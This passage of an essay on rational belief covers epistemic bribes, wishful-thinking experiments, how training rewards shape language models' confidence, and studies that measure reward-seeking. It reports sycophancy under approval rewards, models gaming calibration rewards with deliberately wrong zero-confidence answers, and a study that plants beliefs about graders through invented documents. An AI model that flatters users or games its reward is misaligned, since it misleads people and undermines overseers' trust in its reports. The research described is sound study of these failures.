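In other cases a belief is self-fulfilling. Suppose the chance of recovery is 0.9 for anyone whose credence in it is at least 0.5, and 0.1 for everyone else. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 then both match the chances they produce, and they have the same expected Brier score of 0.09. A credence of 0.5 is not stable, since anyone who had it and understood the situation would see that her chance was 0.9. Neither the evidence nor accuracy favours one of the two stable credences over the other. But the higher one will probably save the patient's life,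 and it is hard to deny that this is a reason to prefer it. An evidentialist can say that it is only a reason to bring the belief about. Still, a patient who adopted the higher credence for this reason would not be believing against her evidence.

#### The children in the garden

Hilary Greaves, who gave the expected-accuracy proof with Wallace, later described a case in which one false belief would be rewarded with many true ones. *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* quotes it. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps, and a child is playing in front of her. More children in a nearby summerhouse can read her mind. If she has credence 0 that there is a child in front of her, they will all come out to play. If she has credence 1, they will roll a fair die and come out only if the number is even.

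Suppose there are ten children in the summerhouse. If Emily admits that she can see the first child, her best credence that any given one of the others will come out is 0.5. If she denies it, she can be certain, correctly, that the others will all come out.

| Emily's credence in the child she sees | Score for that child | Score for the other ten | Total Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
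| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily should therefore expect to be more accurate overall if she denies what she can plainly see. Almost nobody thinks this would be rational. The trade-off resembles the one in Berker's case of the scientist and the religious grant, but here it arises from the same kind of score that supports conditionalization. Greaves and Wallace's proof avoids the problem because it assumes that adopting a credence doesn't affect what the credence is about.

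Some defenders of accuracy make that assumption part of the theory. On their view, a credence should fit the world as it is, and gets no credit for making the world fit it. If we hold fixed what the ten children will do, denying that the first child is there adds 1 to Emily's score. The same restriction gives John Doe a credence of 0.125 rather than despair, because 0.125 is the only credence that matches his chance when he holds it. Both answers are the intuitive ones, but the view is open to Berker's complaint that under such restrictions the value of truth no longer explains anything.

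Another reply also counts the propositions that can be built by combining the eleven claims about individual children, such as "exactly one child is outside" or "the first child is here or the third is not". If Emily denies the first child is there, she is certain of a complete description of the garden that is wrong in one detail. That makes her wrong about exactly half of all the propositions about the garden, so her average Brier score is 0.5. If she admits the child is there, and the others each roll their own die, her average is about 0.25, which is now the better score.

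This reply depends on giving every proposition the same weight, even contrived ones. It also fails against smaller bribes. If the imps asked Emily only to lower her credence in the first child to 0.9, her average score would be 0.005, and she would do better by accepting after all. Holding the facts fixed works against bribes of every size, so it is the better reply, even if it means giving up the idea that people should believe whatever will make them most accurate.

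### How people respond to good and bad news

Economists have tested whether people's beliefs are biased towards what they would like to be true. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people objective information about their own intelligence and beauty. Participants followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news they gave too little weight to the signal's strength, updated much less predictably, and became averse to further information. Whether a signal was favourable made no difference in a neutral control task.

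Engelmann and colleagues cite Möbius and colleagues (2022) for a similar asymmetry in how people update on information that affects their self-image, but add that follow-up studies have had mixed results. They also report a dispute about research by Tali Sharot and others, who found that people discount bad news about their own futures. Critics think ordinary Bayesian updating can explain those results.

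Alexander Coutts compared how people updated their beliefs about matters that affected their self-image, matters that affected their finances, and matters of no importance to them. He found the same asymmetry in all three, which suggests that asymmetric updating need not come from wishful thinking. Barron, in *Belief updating*, asked whether the good-news effect extends to money, and Engelmann and colleagues report that he found no asymmetry in beliefs about the chance of winning prizes.

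Engelmann and colleagues suspected that such studies had found little because they offered people gains rather than threatening them with harm. In their experiments, participants said which of two patterns had appeared on a screen. One pattern meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or a loss of money. Participants' answers did not affect the shock or loss, so they had no financial reason to answer inaccurately. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking by how much less accurate participants were when the threatening pattern appeared.

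| Threat and task | Participants | Accuracy bonus | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, one tilted pattern | 60 | €1 or €20 | 4.1 |
| Loss, one tilted pattern | 221 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 |
| Loss, eight tilted patterns in a row | 426 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 |
| Loss, majority colour among 100 dots | 407 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 |

Across the four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1 per cent for harmless patterns and 69.8 per cent for threatening ones. A fifth experiment, with 600 people, presented the same possible earnings as losses to half of them and as gains to the other half. Wishful thinking was about 14 points with losses, but the effect reversed with gains, to about 5 points in the other direction, perhaps because some participants hedged by betting on the disappointing answer. The difference supports the suspicion that threats matter more than prizes, although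 it doesn't explain why Coutts found asymmetric updating where nothing was at stake.

The results also test whether the formula *p* + *b*/(2*k*) describes people's beliefs. It implies that wishful thinking should grow with the size of the threat and shrink as accuracy becomes more valuable. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made participants report more anxiety, but wishful thinking rose by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. In the first three experiments, participants reported concentrating harder when accuracy bonuses were up to 200 times larger, but they were no more accurate or less wishful.

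A higher bonus helped only in the dots task, where people could take their time and count. Those who said they sometimes counted showed less wishful thinking when the bonus was high. Those who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and showed little wishful thinking whatever the bonus. Those who never counted were right 73 per cent of the time and did not improve with a higher bonus. Because people chose whether to count, comparing these groups gives weaker evidence than comparing bonuses.

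Harder patterns, however, produced more wishful thinking in all four experiments. Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest a different model, in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the ambiguity of the evidence, but not beyond it. On this account, the participants believed what they wanted to as far as the evidence allowed, without weighing comfort against accuracy even unconsciously, and the bonus helped when it led them to get better evidence.

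## What different training rewards teach a system to believe

In the model of the patient's wishful thinking, comfort was a bonus that grew with her credence that the lump was benign. Developers can give a language model a similar bonus during training. They can also reward it for being right, for stating accurate confidence or for following the evidence. These rewards can lead to different answers about the same lump.

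### How training changes a model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights, from which it computes a probability for every word that might come next in a text. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Developers begin by training it to predict text that people have written:

1. The model takes in a passage up to some point and computes its probabilities for the next word.
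2. The training program takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word.
3. It works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower this score, and by how much.
4. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that raises the score, then goes on to another passage.

The logarithmic score is proper, so over many passages the model scores best if its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "benign" follows "the lump was" in half of the passages and "malignant" in the other half, the best probability for each word is 0.5. But these are frequencies of what people write, so if relieved patients post about their results more often than other patients, the model will give "benign" too high a probability.

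Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, works on the model's own answers:

1. The model produces several answers to the same prompt.
2. A person, a program or another model gives each answer a number, the reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
4. It changes the weights so that answers above the average become more probable and answers below it become less probable.

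Suppose a model gives four answers about the patient's lump. Two say "benign" and get a reward of 1 each, and two say "malignant" and get 0. The average reward is 0.5, so training makes "benign" more likely and "malignant" less likely. The change is the same whether a pathologist or a frightened relative gave the rewards.

Neither process is the same as updating on a particular patient's result. A trained model can respond to a biopsy report in its prompt without any change to its weights, but training determines how it responds to such reports.

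### How a reward tilts probabilities

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The usual penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. Training then aims for the highest value of the average reward minus this penalty. If *r* is the reward for an answer, the best new model has

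new probability = old probability × exp(*r*/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For any choice of new probabilities, the quantity that training maximises equals β log *Z* minus β times the divergence from the probabilities in this formula. The first term is fixed and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is to match the formula exactly.

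For now, let the probability that a model answers "benign" stand for its credence. Suppose a model has seen the patient's result and answers "benign" with probability 0.2. Raters like that answer and give it a reward *r* of 0.69β, so exp(*r*/β) is about 2. For comparison, suppose a second model, with β = 1, answers "benign" with probability 0.5 before it sees the result. Its reward for an answer is the log-likelihood of the result, which is the logarithm of the probability that the result would have if that answer were true.

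| Reward | Answer | Old probability | Multiplier | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for "benign" | Benign | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| | Malignant | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 2/3 |
| Log-likelihood of the result | Benign | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| | Malignant | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The second reward produces conditionalization and the first produces wishful thinking, although the arithmetic is the same. Doubling the weight of "benign" has the same effect as a test result that is twice as likely if the lump is benign as if it is not, so the model becomes as confident as if it had received reassuring evidence, even though there was none. Whether training moves a model towards the truth therefore depends on what determines the reward.

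The match with conditionalization also depends on β. With β = 2, the log-likelihood reward moves the model only to 1/3, and with β = 0.5 it moves the model to 0.059, which would be right only after two such results. Repeating the training causes a similar problem. If developers take the trained model as the new starting point and apply the bonus again, the probability of "benign" goes from 1/3 to 1/2 and then to 2/3. As β shrinks towards zero, the best model gives the highest-reward answer every time.

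The table compares simple versions of four kinds of reward. It shows the average reward that three answers would get under each, given a 0.8 probability that the lump is malignant. In the approval column, the rater is a patient who wants to hear that the lump is benign.

| Answer | Approval | Correctness | Correctness and calibration | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly benign | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
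| Certainly malignant | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Malignant, with confidence 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 |

The third column uses a reward described below. The last column is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability of malignancy and 0.8.

### Approval

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, often through a second model that predicts the ratings. A pathologist who knows what the lump is can reward an accurate answer, but a patient who rates the answer on the evening she reads it can judge only how it seems to her. If she prefers reassurance, her rating works like the bonus in the example. Researchers call it "sycophancy" when a model tends to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

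In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them. The company later wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the influence of the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

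The effect of rewarding approval can be hard to detect in a model's answers because it usually acts alongside evidence. Suppose the reward combines the log-likelihood of the result with the patient's preference, and the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for "benign". After one unfavourable result, the weights are 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.2 for "benign" and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "malignant", so the probability of "benign" falls to 1/3. A second unfavourable result lowers it to 0.2. Someone who checked only whether bad news made the model less optimistic would find nothing wrong, although the evidence alone supports 0.059.

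### Correct final answers

For a mathematics problem or a factual question, a program can check the final answer and award 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. People's preference for good news then doesn't affect the reward. But a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer that the evidence supports, and "I don't know" gets no more than a mistake. A model with a one-in-five chance of being right therefore does better by guessing, and it gains nothing by stating how sure it is.

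Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with this reward. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. In two-thirds of the training questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs. Accuracy on complete questions rose from 39.7 to 63.0 per cent. They also measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for instance, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

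Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, but their figures are mixed. Calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA itself. The trained model stated a confidence above 0.9 almost every time, so the error fell only because more of its answers were right. The error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed.

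Correctness training can also break the link between how often a model gives an answer and how well the evidence supports it. If the probability of malignancy is 0.8, the model earns the most reward on average by answering "malignant" every time rather than four times in five. This is a sensible way to choose a single answer, but anyone who asked the model ten times and treated the share of "malignant" answers as its credence would conclude that it was certain.

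Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, studied this narrowing with DDXPlus, a collection of medical cases in which several diagnoses may be plausible. They took three separate answers per case from a model trained to give one correct diagnosis. The answers scored 0.62 for diversity, where 1 means all three differ. A second model, rewarded for every correct diagnosis in a list of three, scored 1.00, partly because the reward also required different answers. It named an average of 0.79 correct diagnoses per case, compared with 0.62 for the first model. But it did worse when only the first diagnosis counted, getting 42 per cent of cases right, while the first model got 50 per cent right.

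### Calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is the correctness reward minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

One might worry that the two parts would conflict, since a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an absurd answer with no confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove that they don't. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected reward is

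*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

Because the Brier score is proper, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the patient's case, an honest "malignant, 0.8" has an expected reward of 0.64, compared with only 0.04 for an honest "benign, 0.2".

The reward encourages a model to use evidence as well as to be calibrated. If half of all lumps are benign, a model that ignores every biopsy result and always answers "benign, 0.5" is perfectly calibrated, but its average reward is 0.25, compared with the 0.64 it could get by using the results.

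On HotpotQA, RLCR left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1 per cent, and reduced the calibration error to 0.03. On the six unfamiliar datasets the error was 0.21, which is still large but less than half the error after correctness training. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to estimate the chance that each answer from the correctness-trained model was right. Its calibration errors were not much higher, at 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, so developers can get much of the benefit by adding a second model afterwards.

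Most of RLCR's improvement seems to come from the reward, not from having the model write out its doubts before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip this step, its error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-trained model to write out its doubts, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The stated confidences still do not always obey the laws of probability. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, at most one of which could be right, and added up the confidences in the different answers. On unfamiliar questions the sum often exceeded 1, though by less than it did after correctness training. Anyone who bet at odds matching these confidences could be sold a set of bets that guaranteed a loss, known as a Dutch book.

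#### Deliberately wrong answers

Not every proper score can replace the Brier score. With a logarithmic score, a right answer given with confidence *q* earns 1 + log *q* and a wrong one earns log(1 − *q*). Honest confidence still gives the highest expected reward for any particular answer. But when an answer has an even chance of being right, giving it with honest confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

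The problem comes from the size of the penalty relative to the bonus for correctness. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for stating a very low confidence in an answer that turns out to be right has no limit, so no fixed bonus can always offset it. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, the size of RLCR's bonus. But doubling the Brier penalty without raising the bonus brings the problem back, so a bounded score is not enough by itself.

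| Chance that the best answer is right | RLCR | Double Brier penalty | Logarithmic score | Deliberately wrong, zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic version on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. After training, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time, and its accuracy was 0. A model trained with the Brier version was right 34.4 per cent of the time. On HotpotQA, though, the model trained with the logarithmic version reached 59.5 per cent accuracy, and they saw no sign of gaming.

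Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found reward gaming on realistic questions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. The table shows the model's accuracy on the HotpotQA version with missing paragraphs and on the easy problems in DeepMath-103K, one of the mathematics sets.

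| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA, the rewards that can be gamed did proportionally more damage on harder questions. The theory predicts this, because the model's best answer to a harder question is more often too uncertain to be worth giving. Some trained models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. On the other mathematics set and on the unmodified HotpotQA, these rewards did much less damage or almost none, so an incentive to game the reward doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do it in training.

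A fall in accuracy doesn't prove gaming either. A model trained with one of Tan and colleagues' own rewards reached only 33.1 per cent accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, even though that reward provably gives no incentive to answer wrongly. The "Unknown" answers and the pattern across difficulty levels are better evidence of gaming.

The reward counts "unknown" as a wrong answer, though a patient might find it admirably honest. A model that has learned to say it withholds a best guess that may have nearly an even chance of being right. If developers want a model to abstain below some level of confidence, they can choose that level openly instead of leaving it to an accidental feature of the score.

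Tan and colleagues also compared several rewards that all make honest confidence the best policy but penalise errors unequally. Models tended to end up more confident under rewards that penalised overconfidence less than underconfidence, and less confident under rewards that penalised it more. All of these rewards would produce honest confidence if training were perfect, but real training stops short of that.

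### Fit with the evidence

Correctness and calibration rewards both depend on how things turn out. If a patient's lump is benign, a model that said "benign" on bad evidence gets a higher reward than one that said "malignant" on good evidence. Over many cases this luck averages out, but it makes each training example less reliable. A reward could instead depend only on what the evidence supports.

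*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward of this kind, called Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs. In one of the paper's tasks, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent, a model that sees images and takes actions, has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so the cylinder is under cup 2 or cup 4, with probability 1/2 each. The agent can lift another cup or name its answer.

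A reward for the final answer would be 1 or 0 for naming cup 4, depending on luck. A judge who knew where the cylinder was could do worse and reward the agent for claiming to know that it was under cup 4. But the program that simulates the cups contains the rules of the game, so it can calculate the exact posterior from the agent's observations. It starts with the prior over all possible locations and removes those the observations rule out.

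Sin and colleagues define an ideal "teacher" that chooses its actions using this posterior. The teacher compares its chance of being right if it answers now with what it could expect after another look, as the patient did when deciding whether to have a test. The agent's reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would take it. The reward is about 0 for lifting cup 2 or cup 4, but −7.42 for naming cup 4, even if the cylinder is there. One unnecessary look brings only a small penalty for delay.

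Three open models with 4 or 8 billion parameters were trained with the new reward on one set of games, then tested on new games from that set and on two unfamiliar benchmarks. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Two standard methods that rewarded only the final result lowered accuracy by 1.0 and 5.1 points, while a method using a judge who knew the hidden answer raised it by 7.9 points. With the new reward, premature answers fell from 76–87 per cent of the models' answers to a still common 44–46 per cent.

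#### Better use of the same beliefs

Before each action, the agent lists the answers it still treats as possible, such as "cups 2, 4". The reward ignores this list, so Sin and colleagues can compare stated beliefs with behaviour. When untrained models listed several answers, and the evidence did leave the matter open, they gave an answer anyway on 3 to 68 per cent of turns. After training, they did so on 0.1 to 2.2 per cent.

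The lists themselves did not become consistently more accurate. On new games from the training set, the share of exactly right lists rose for one model, from 47.8 to 60.3 per cent, but mainly because fewer of its lists were unreadable. It fell for the other two, from 46.8 to 41.0 and from 48.4 to 45.5 per cent. On one unfamiliar benchmark it fell for all three. In situations that both trained and untrained agents reached, the trained agents less often narrowed the list to one answer too soon. But when they did narrow it to one, that answer was often wrong.

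The trained agents became more accurate almost entirely because they gathered more evidence before answering. With the same amount of evidence, they were no more accurate than the untrained agents, and on the training games they were 8.5 points less accurate. The reward taught them to act on their stated beliefs, but those beliefs were still often mistaken.

When Sin and colleagues added a reward for the list itself, two of the three models produced more accurate lists on the training games, but none of the three gave more right answers. The agents now answered almost every time the list named only one possibility. One model did so on 98 per cent of these turns when the evidence left only one answer, but also on 95 per cent when it left several. With only the reward for the list, that model was no more accurate than before on the training games, and its score on simulated household tasks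 fell from 34.0 to 19.7 per cent.

These tasks leave out much of what makes the patient's case difficult. Lifting a cup shows for certain what is under it, so agents could find the posterior by elimination and never had to weigh a result that was only four times as likely under one hypothesis as under another. The method also needs a program that has the prior and the probability of each observation, and few real medical questions have such a program.

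### Training beliefs and training decisions

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models uncertain evidence and rewarded beliefs and decisions separately. A language model either estimated the probability of an event or chose between two actions with specified possible losses. The tasks involved tables of past observations, hail forecasts, and clinical notes on patients who might have a respiratory infection. All the cases came from artificial probability models, so the correct probabilities were available.

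They divide the loss from a bad decision into two parts: the loss from acting on the stated probability instead of the correct one, and the further loss or gain from not acting on the stated probability. In the patient's earlier choice, an operation did 2 units of harm and leaving a malignant lump did 6. At the correct probability of malignancy, 0.8, leaving the lump has an expected harm of 4.8. Suppose a model puts the probability at 0.3 but recommends the operation. Its stated probability supports leaving the lump, since 0.3 × 6 is less than 2, and acting on it would have added 2.8 units of expected harm. Recommending the operation avoids that harm, so the second part is a gain of 2.8 and the total loss is zero, even though the stated probability is wrong.

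Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, another small open model, in several ways. Belief-only training rewarded it for stating probabilities close to the correct ones, and decision-only training rewarded it for choosing actions with a low expected loss. The table shows how training changed the model's belief loss and decision loss when they asked for the belief and the decision in separate conversations. Losses are scaled so that the worst possible loss is 1, and negative numbers are improvements.

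| Task | Belief-only: loss from beliefs | Belief-only: total loss | Decision-only: loss from beliefs | Decision-only: total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | −0.045 | −0.031 | −0.013 | −0.015 |
| Hail | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.020 | −0.184 |
| Clinical notes | −0.079 | −0.025 | −0.035 | −0.180 |

On hail and clinical notes, each kind of training mostly improved what it rewarded. Sun and colleagues suggest that decision-only training taught the model a shortcut from evidence to action. But on the tables, belief-only training reduced the total loss about twice as much as decision-only training, so rewarding decisions was not always the better way to improve them.

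The weak effect on beliefs is surprising because the decisions carried a lot of information about probabilities. Sun and colleagues varied the costs so that the best action changed at probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Correct choices at all nine settings would have shown the probability to within about a tenth. Brown's practical argument for conditionalization also relies on the idea that someone with the wrong credence will choose badly in some decision. But a system can make good decisions without being able to report the credence that would justify them, or at least without reporting it when asked.

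The gap narrowed when the model stated its belief before making the decision in the same conversation. On hail, belief-only training reduced the total loss by 0.111 instead of 0.024, while the benefit of decision-only training shrank from 0.184 to 0.032. The model apparently relied more on the probability it had just written down. Training on a mixture of belief and decision questions improved both, whichever way Sun and colleagues asked. They caution that a stated probability may not reflect what the model uses internally.

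#### Whose posterior?

Even a reward for following the evidence depends on an assumption about what the evidence supports. Sun and colleagues tested larger models, without further training, on tables of cases with several yes-or-no features. They calculated the correct probability by assuming that only the *number* of features present mattered, but did not tell the models this. A model could reasonably look instead for past cases with exactly the same features.

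Scoring the answers by this second method reduced the average loss on the five-feature tables by about a quarter. For GPT-5.5 with a moderate amount of reasoning, the loss fell from 0.021 to roughly zero. The apparent failure to follow the evidence was largely a different assumption about how to read it. Conditionalization doesn't specify which prior to start from, so a developer who rewards fit with a posterior must choose the prior for the system.

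#### Learning from a Bayesian example

A developer can also teach updating without a reward. Sin and colleagues briefly describe Bayesian teaching, a method from Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026), which trains a model to imitate an assistant that reasons by Bayes' rule. The model is again learning to predict text, but the text now comes from a program that conditionalizes. If the assistant states a probability of 0.8 after the patient's result, the model is trained to state 0.8 whether or not the lump turns out to be malignant. In principle, a model could learn the same figure by predicting the true diagnosis in many similar cases, but each case would be labeled only "benign" or "malignant".

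Sin and colleagues also trained their models to copy what their ideal teacher did in games the teacher won, but this raised accuracy by an average of only 2.4 points, compared with 17.1 for the reward. The copied games showed the models when the teacher stopped looking, but not the posterior that made it reasonable to stop.

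## Testing whether a system responds to evidence or to reward

Suppose a model reads a patient's biopsy result and correctly gives a probability of 0.8 that the lump is malignant. It may give this answer because the result is four times as likely if the lump is malignant as if it is benign, or because the grader, which scores its answers, rewards it. If the grader rewards accuracy, both explanations predict the same answer to every question, so no number of correct answers can show which explanation is true.

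Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention two well-known systems that gave the right outputs for the wrong reasons. One was supposed to collect a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. The other learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray rather than the signs of pneumonia in it. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

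### Changing one thing at a time

The two explanations make different predictions when the most accurate answer is not the most rewarded one. The table shows how probable each kind of system would say it is that a lump is benign, if some graders reward accuracy and others reward reassurance whatever the result.

| Biopsy result | What the grader rewards | System that follows the evidence | System that follows the grader |
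|---|---|---|---|
| Points to malignancy | Accuracy | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clear | Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Points to malignancy | Reassurance | 0.2 | 1 |
| Clear | Reassurance | 0.8 | 1 |

To tell whether a system responds to evidence or to reward, a tester has to keep the evidence the same and change what the system believes about its grader. Changing only the evidence can't distinguish the two when the grader rewards accuracy, because a system that responds to reward also has to read the evidence to tell which answer will score well.

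Such a test shows what an answer depends on, which is good but imperfect evidence of what it is based on. A patient might believe her lump is malignant because of her test result, although she would have believed it out of pessimism if the result had been clear. Changing the result would then not change her belief, even though she based it on the result.

The test also misses some effects of reward. Someone praised for years for being cheerful could say "benign" out of habit, without thinking of praise. Similarly, training can give a model a habit of reassuring people that doesn't depend on its beliefs about graders. Changing those beliefs would then make no difference to its answers, even though past rewards would explain them.

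### Can a language model base a belief on a reason?

A system can base a belief on a reason only if it has beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that having beliefs takes more than carrying information. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything about it. Like Shah, they hold that truth is the standard of correctness for belief.

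On their argument, a model that has only learned to predict text may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Its internal states do what they are supposed to do if they help predict the text, whether or not they are true. But developers often then train models on human ratings. If the raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they help produce them, and truth can become part of the states' standard of correctness.

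This makes whether a model has beliefs depend on what it is rewarded for. Raters can reward only what seems true to them, and they also reward answers for being helpful, concise or pleasant. If selection determines what a model's states aim at, the states of a model trained purely for approval would aim at approval, and by the same argument they would not be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues therefore need to explain how large a part truthfulness must play in the reward for a model to have beliefs.

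Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead ask whether describing models as having beliefs helps predict what they do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about every case, some requesting a probability and others a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

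They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number *z*, the model's supposed degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

log-odds of acting = *α* + *β* × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The numbers *α* and *β* can differ between questions but not between cases, so *z* has to account for everything the answers about a case have in common. If a model's answers were unrelated to one another, a *z* inferred from some of them would not predict the rest.

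For the most capable models, it ranked pairs of held-back answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together.

The strongest models also treated equivalent questions alike. In the patient's earlier choice, an operation meant a loss of 2 units and leaving a malignant lump meant a loss of 6. One could tell a model to operate if the probability of malignancy is above one third, tell it that missing a cancer is twice as bad as operating needlessly, or present the operation as a bet that gains 2 points if the lump is malignant and loses 1 if it isn't. These descriptions call for the same decision, but weaker models often changed their threshold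 with the description.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that models have beliefs. The results also leave open what a model bases its estimates on. A model that raised its estimate of a benign lump to 0.8 whenever a patient sounded frightened, and then relied on 0.8 in every decision, would be just as predictable as a model that followed the biopsy result.

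#### The case against basing

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues that the outputs of language models lack proper basing. He tested models on two engineering tasks in which they had to choose a change and explain why it would help. In the first, they adjusted how a compiler turns code into machine instructions. About 72 per cent of their changes succeeded, but only 41 per cent of their explanations matched what happened. In one case, a change made the program faster, but not by reducing the memory delays that the explanation mentioned.

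The second task was to choose settings for a machine-learning program, whose workings are easier to observe. In this task, 90 per cent of the explanations were right, but only 60 per cent of the changes helped. Chacón Sartori concludes that the models did not act *because of* a correct understanding in either task.

A model can act on an explanation even if the explanation is false or the action fails. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of a false theory has based the prescription on that theory, even if the drug works for some other reason. The same is true of a doctor who chooses a drug because of a correct diagnosis and finds that it doesn't work. To show that a model's action isn't based on its explanation, a tester would have to change the model's view of the problem and find that the action stayed the same.

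Chacón Sartori also reports that models did worse with extended feedback, whereas a system that based its choices on evidence should improve as the evidence accumulates. This result is more relevant because the evidence varied. But a long record of feedback can make a task harder in other ways, so the decline doesn't prove that the models failed to use the feedback. He accepts that two tasks can show only that such failures are possible, not how common they are.

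### Two copies with opposite beliefs about the grader

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, published a test of reward-seeking. They wanted to change what a model believed about its grader and see whether the model's behaviour changed. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been unreliable, because capable models may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. In one example, a model said it should do what users wanted because graders would reward that.

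They used a method called synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents that treat some claim as true:

1. They describe a world in which graders reward one thing and another authority wants the opposite. The other authority may be the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law.
2. A language model expands the description into about 4,600 documents for each authority, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents say what the authorities prefer but don't show AI models complying, since a model could simply copy that behaviour.
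3. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents in which the two authorities have swapped preferences.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The second authority solves a problem that Højmark and colleagues call belief transfer. If a model learns that graders reward a certain style of code, it may infer that users like that style too, and adopt it to please them. In their preliminary experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored one style, inferred that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style. When users in the documents want the opposite of what graders reward, the model cannot please both.

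For a feature *f* of the model's behaviour, the measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the other authority doesn't − rate of *f* when the other authority wants *f* and the grader doesn't

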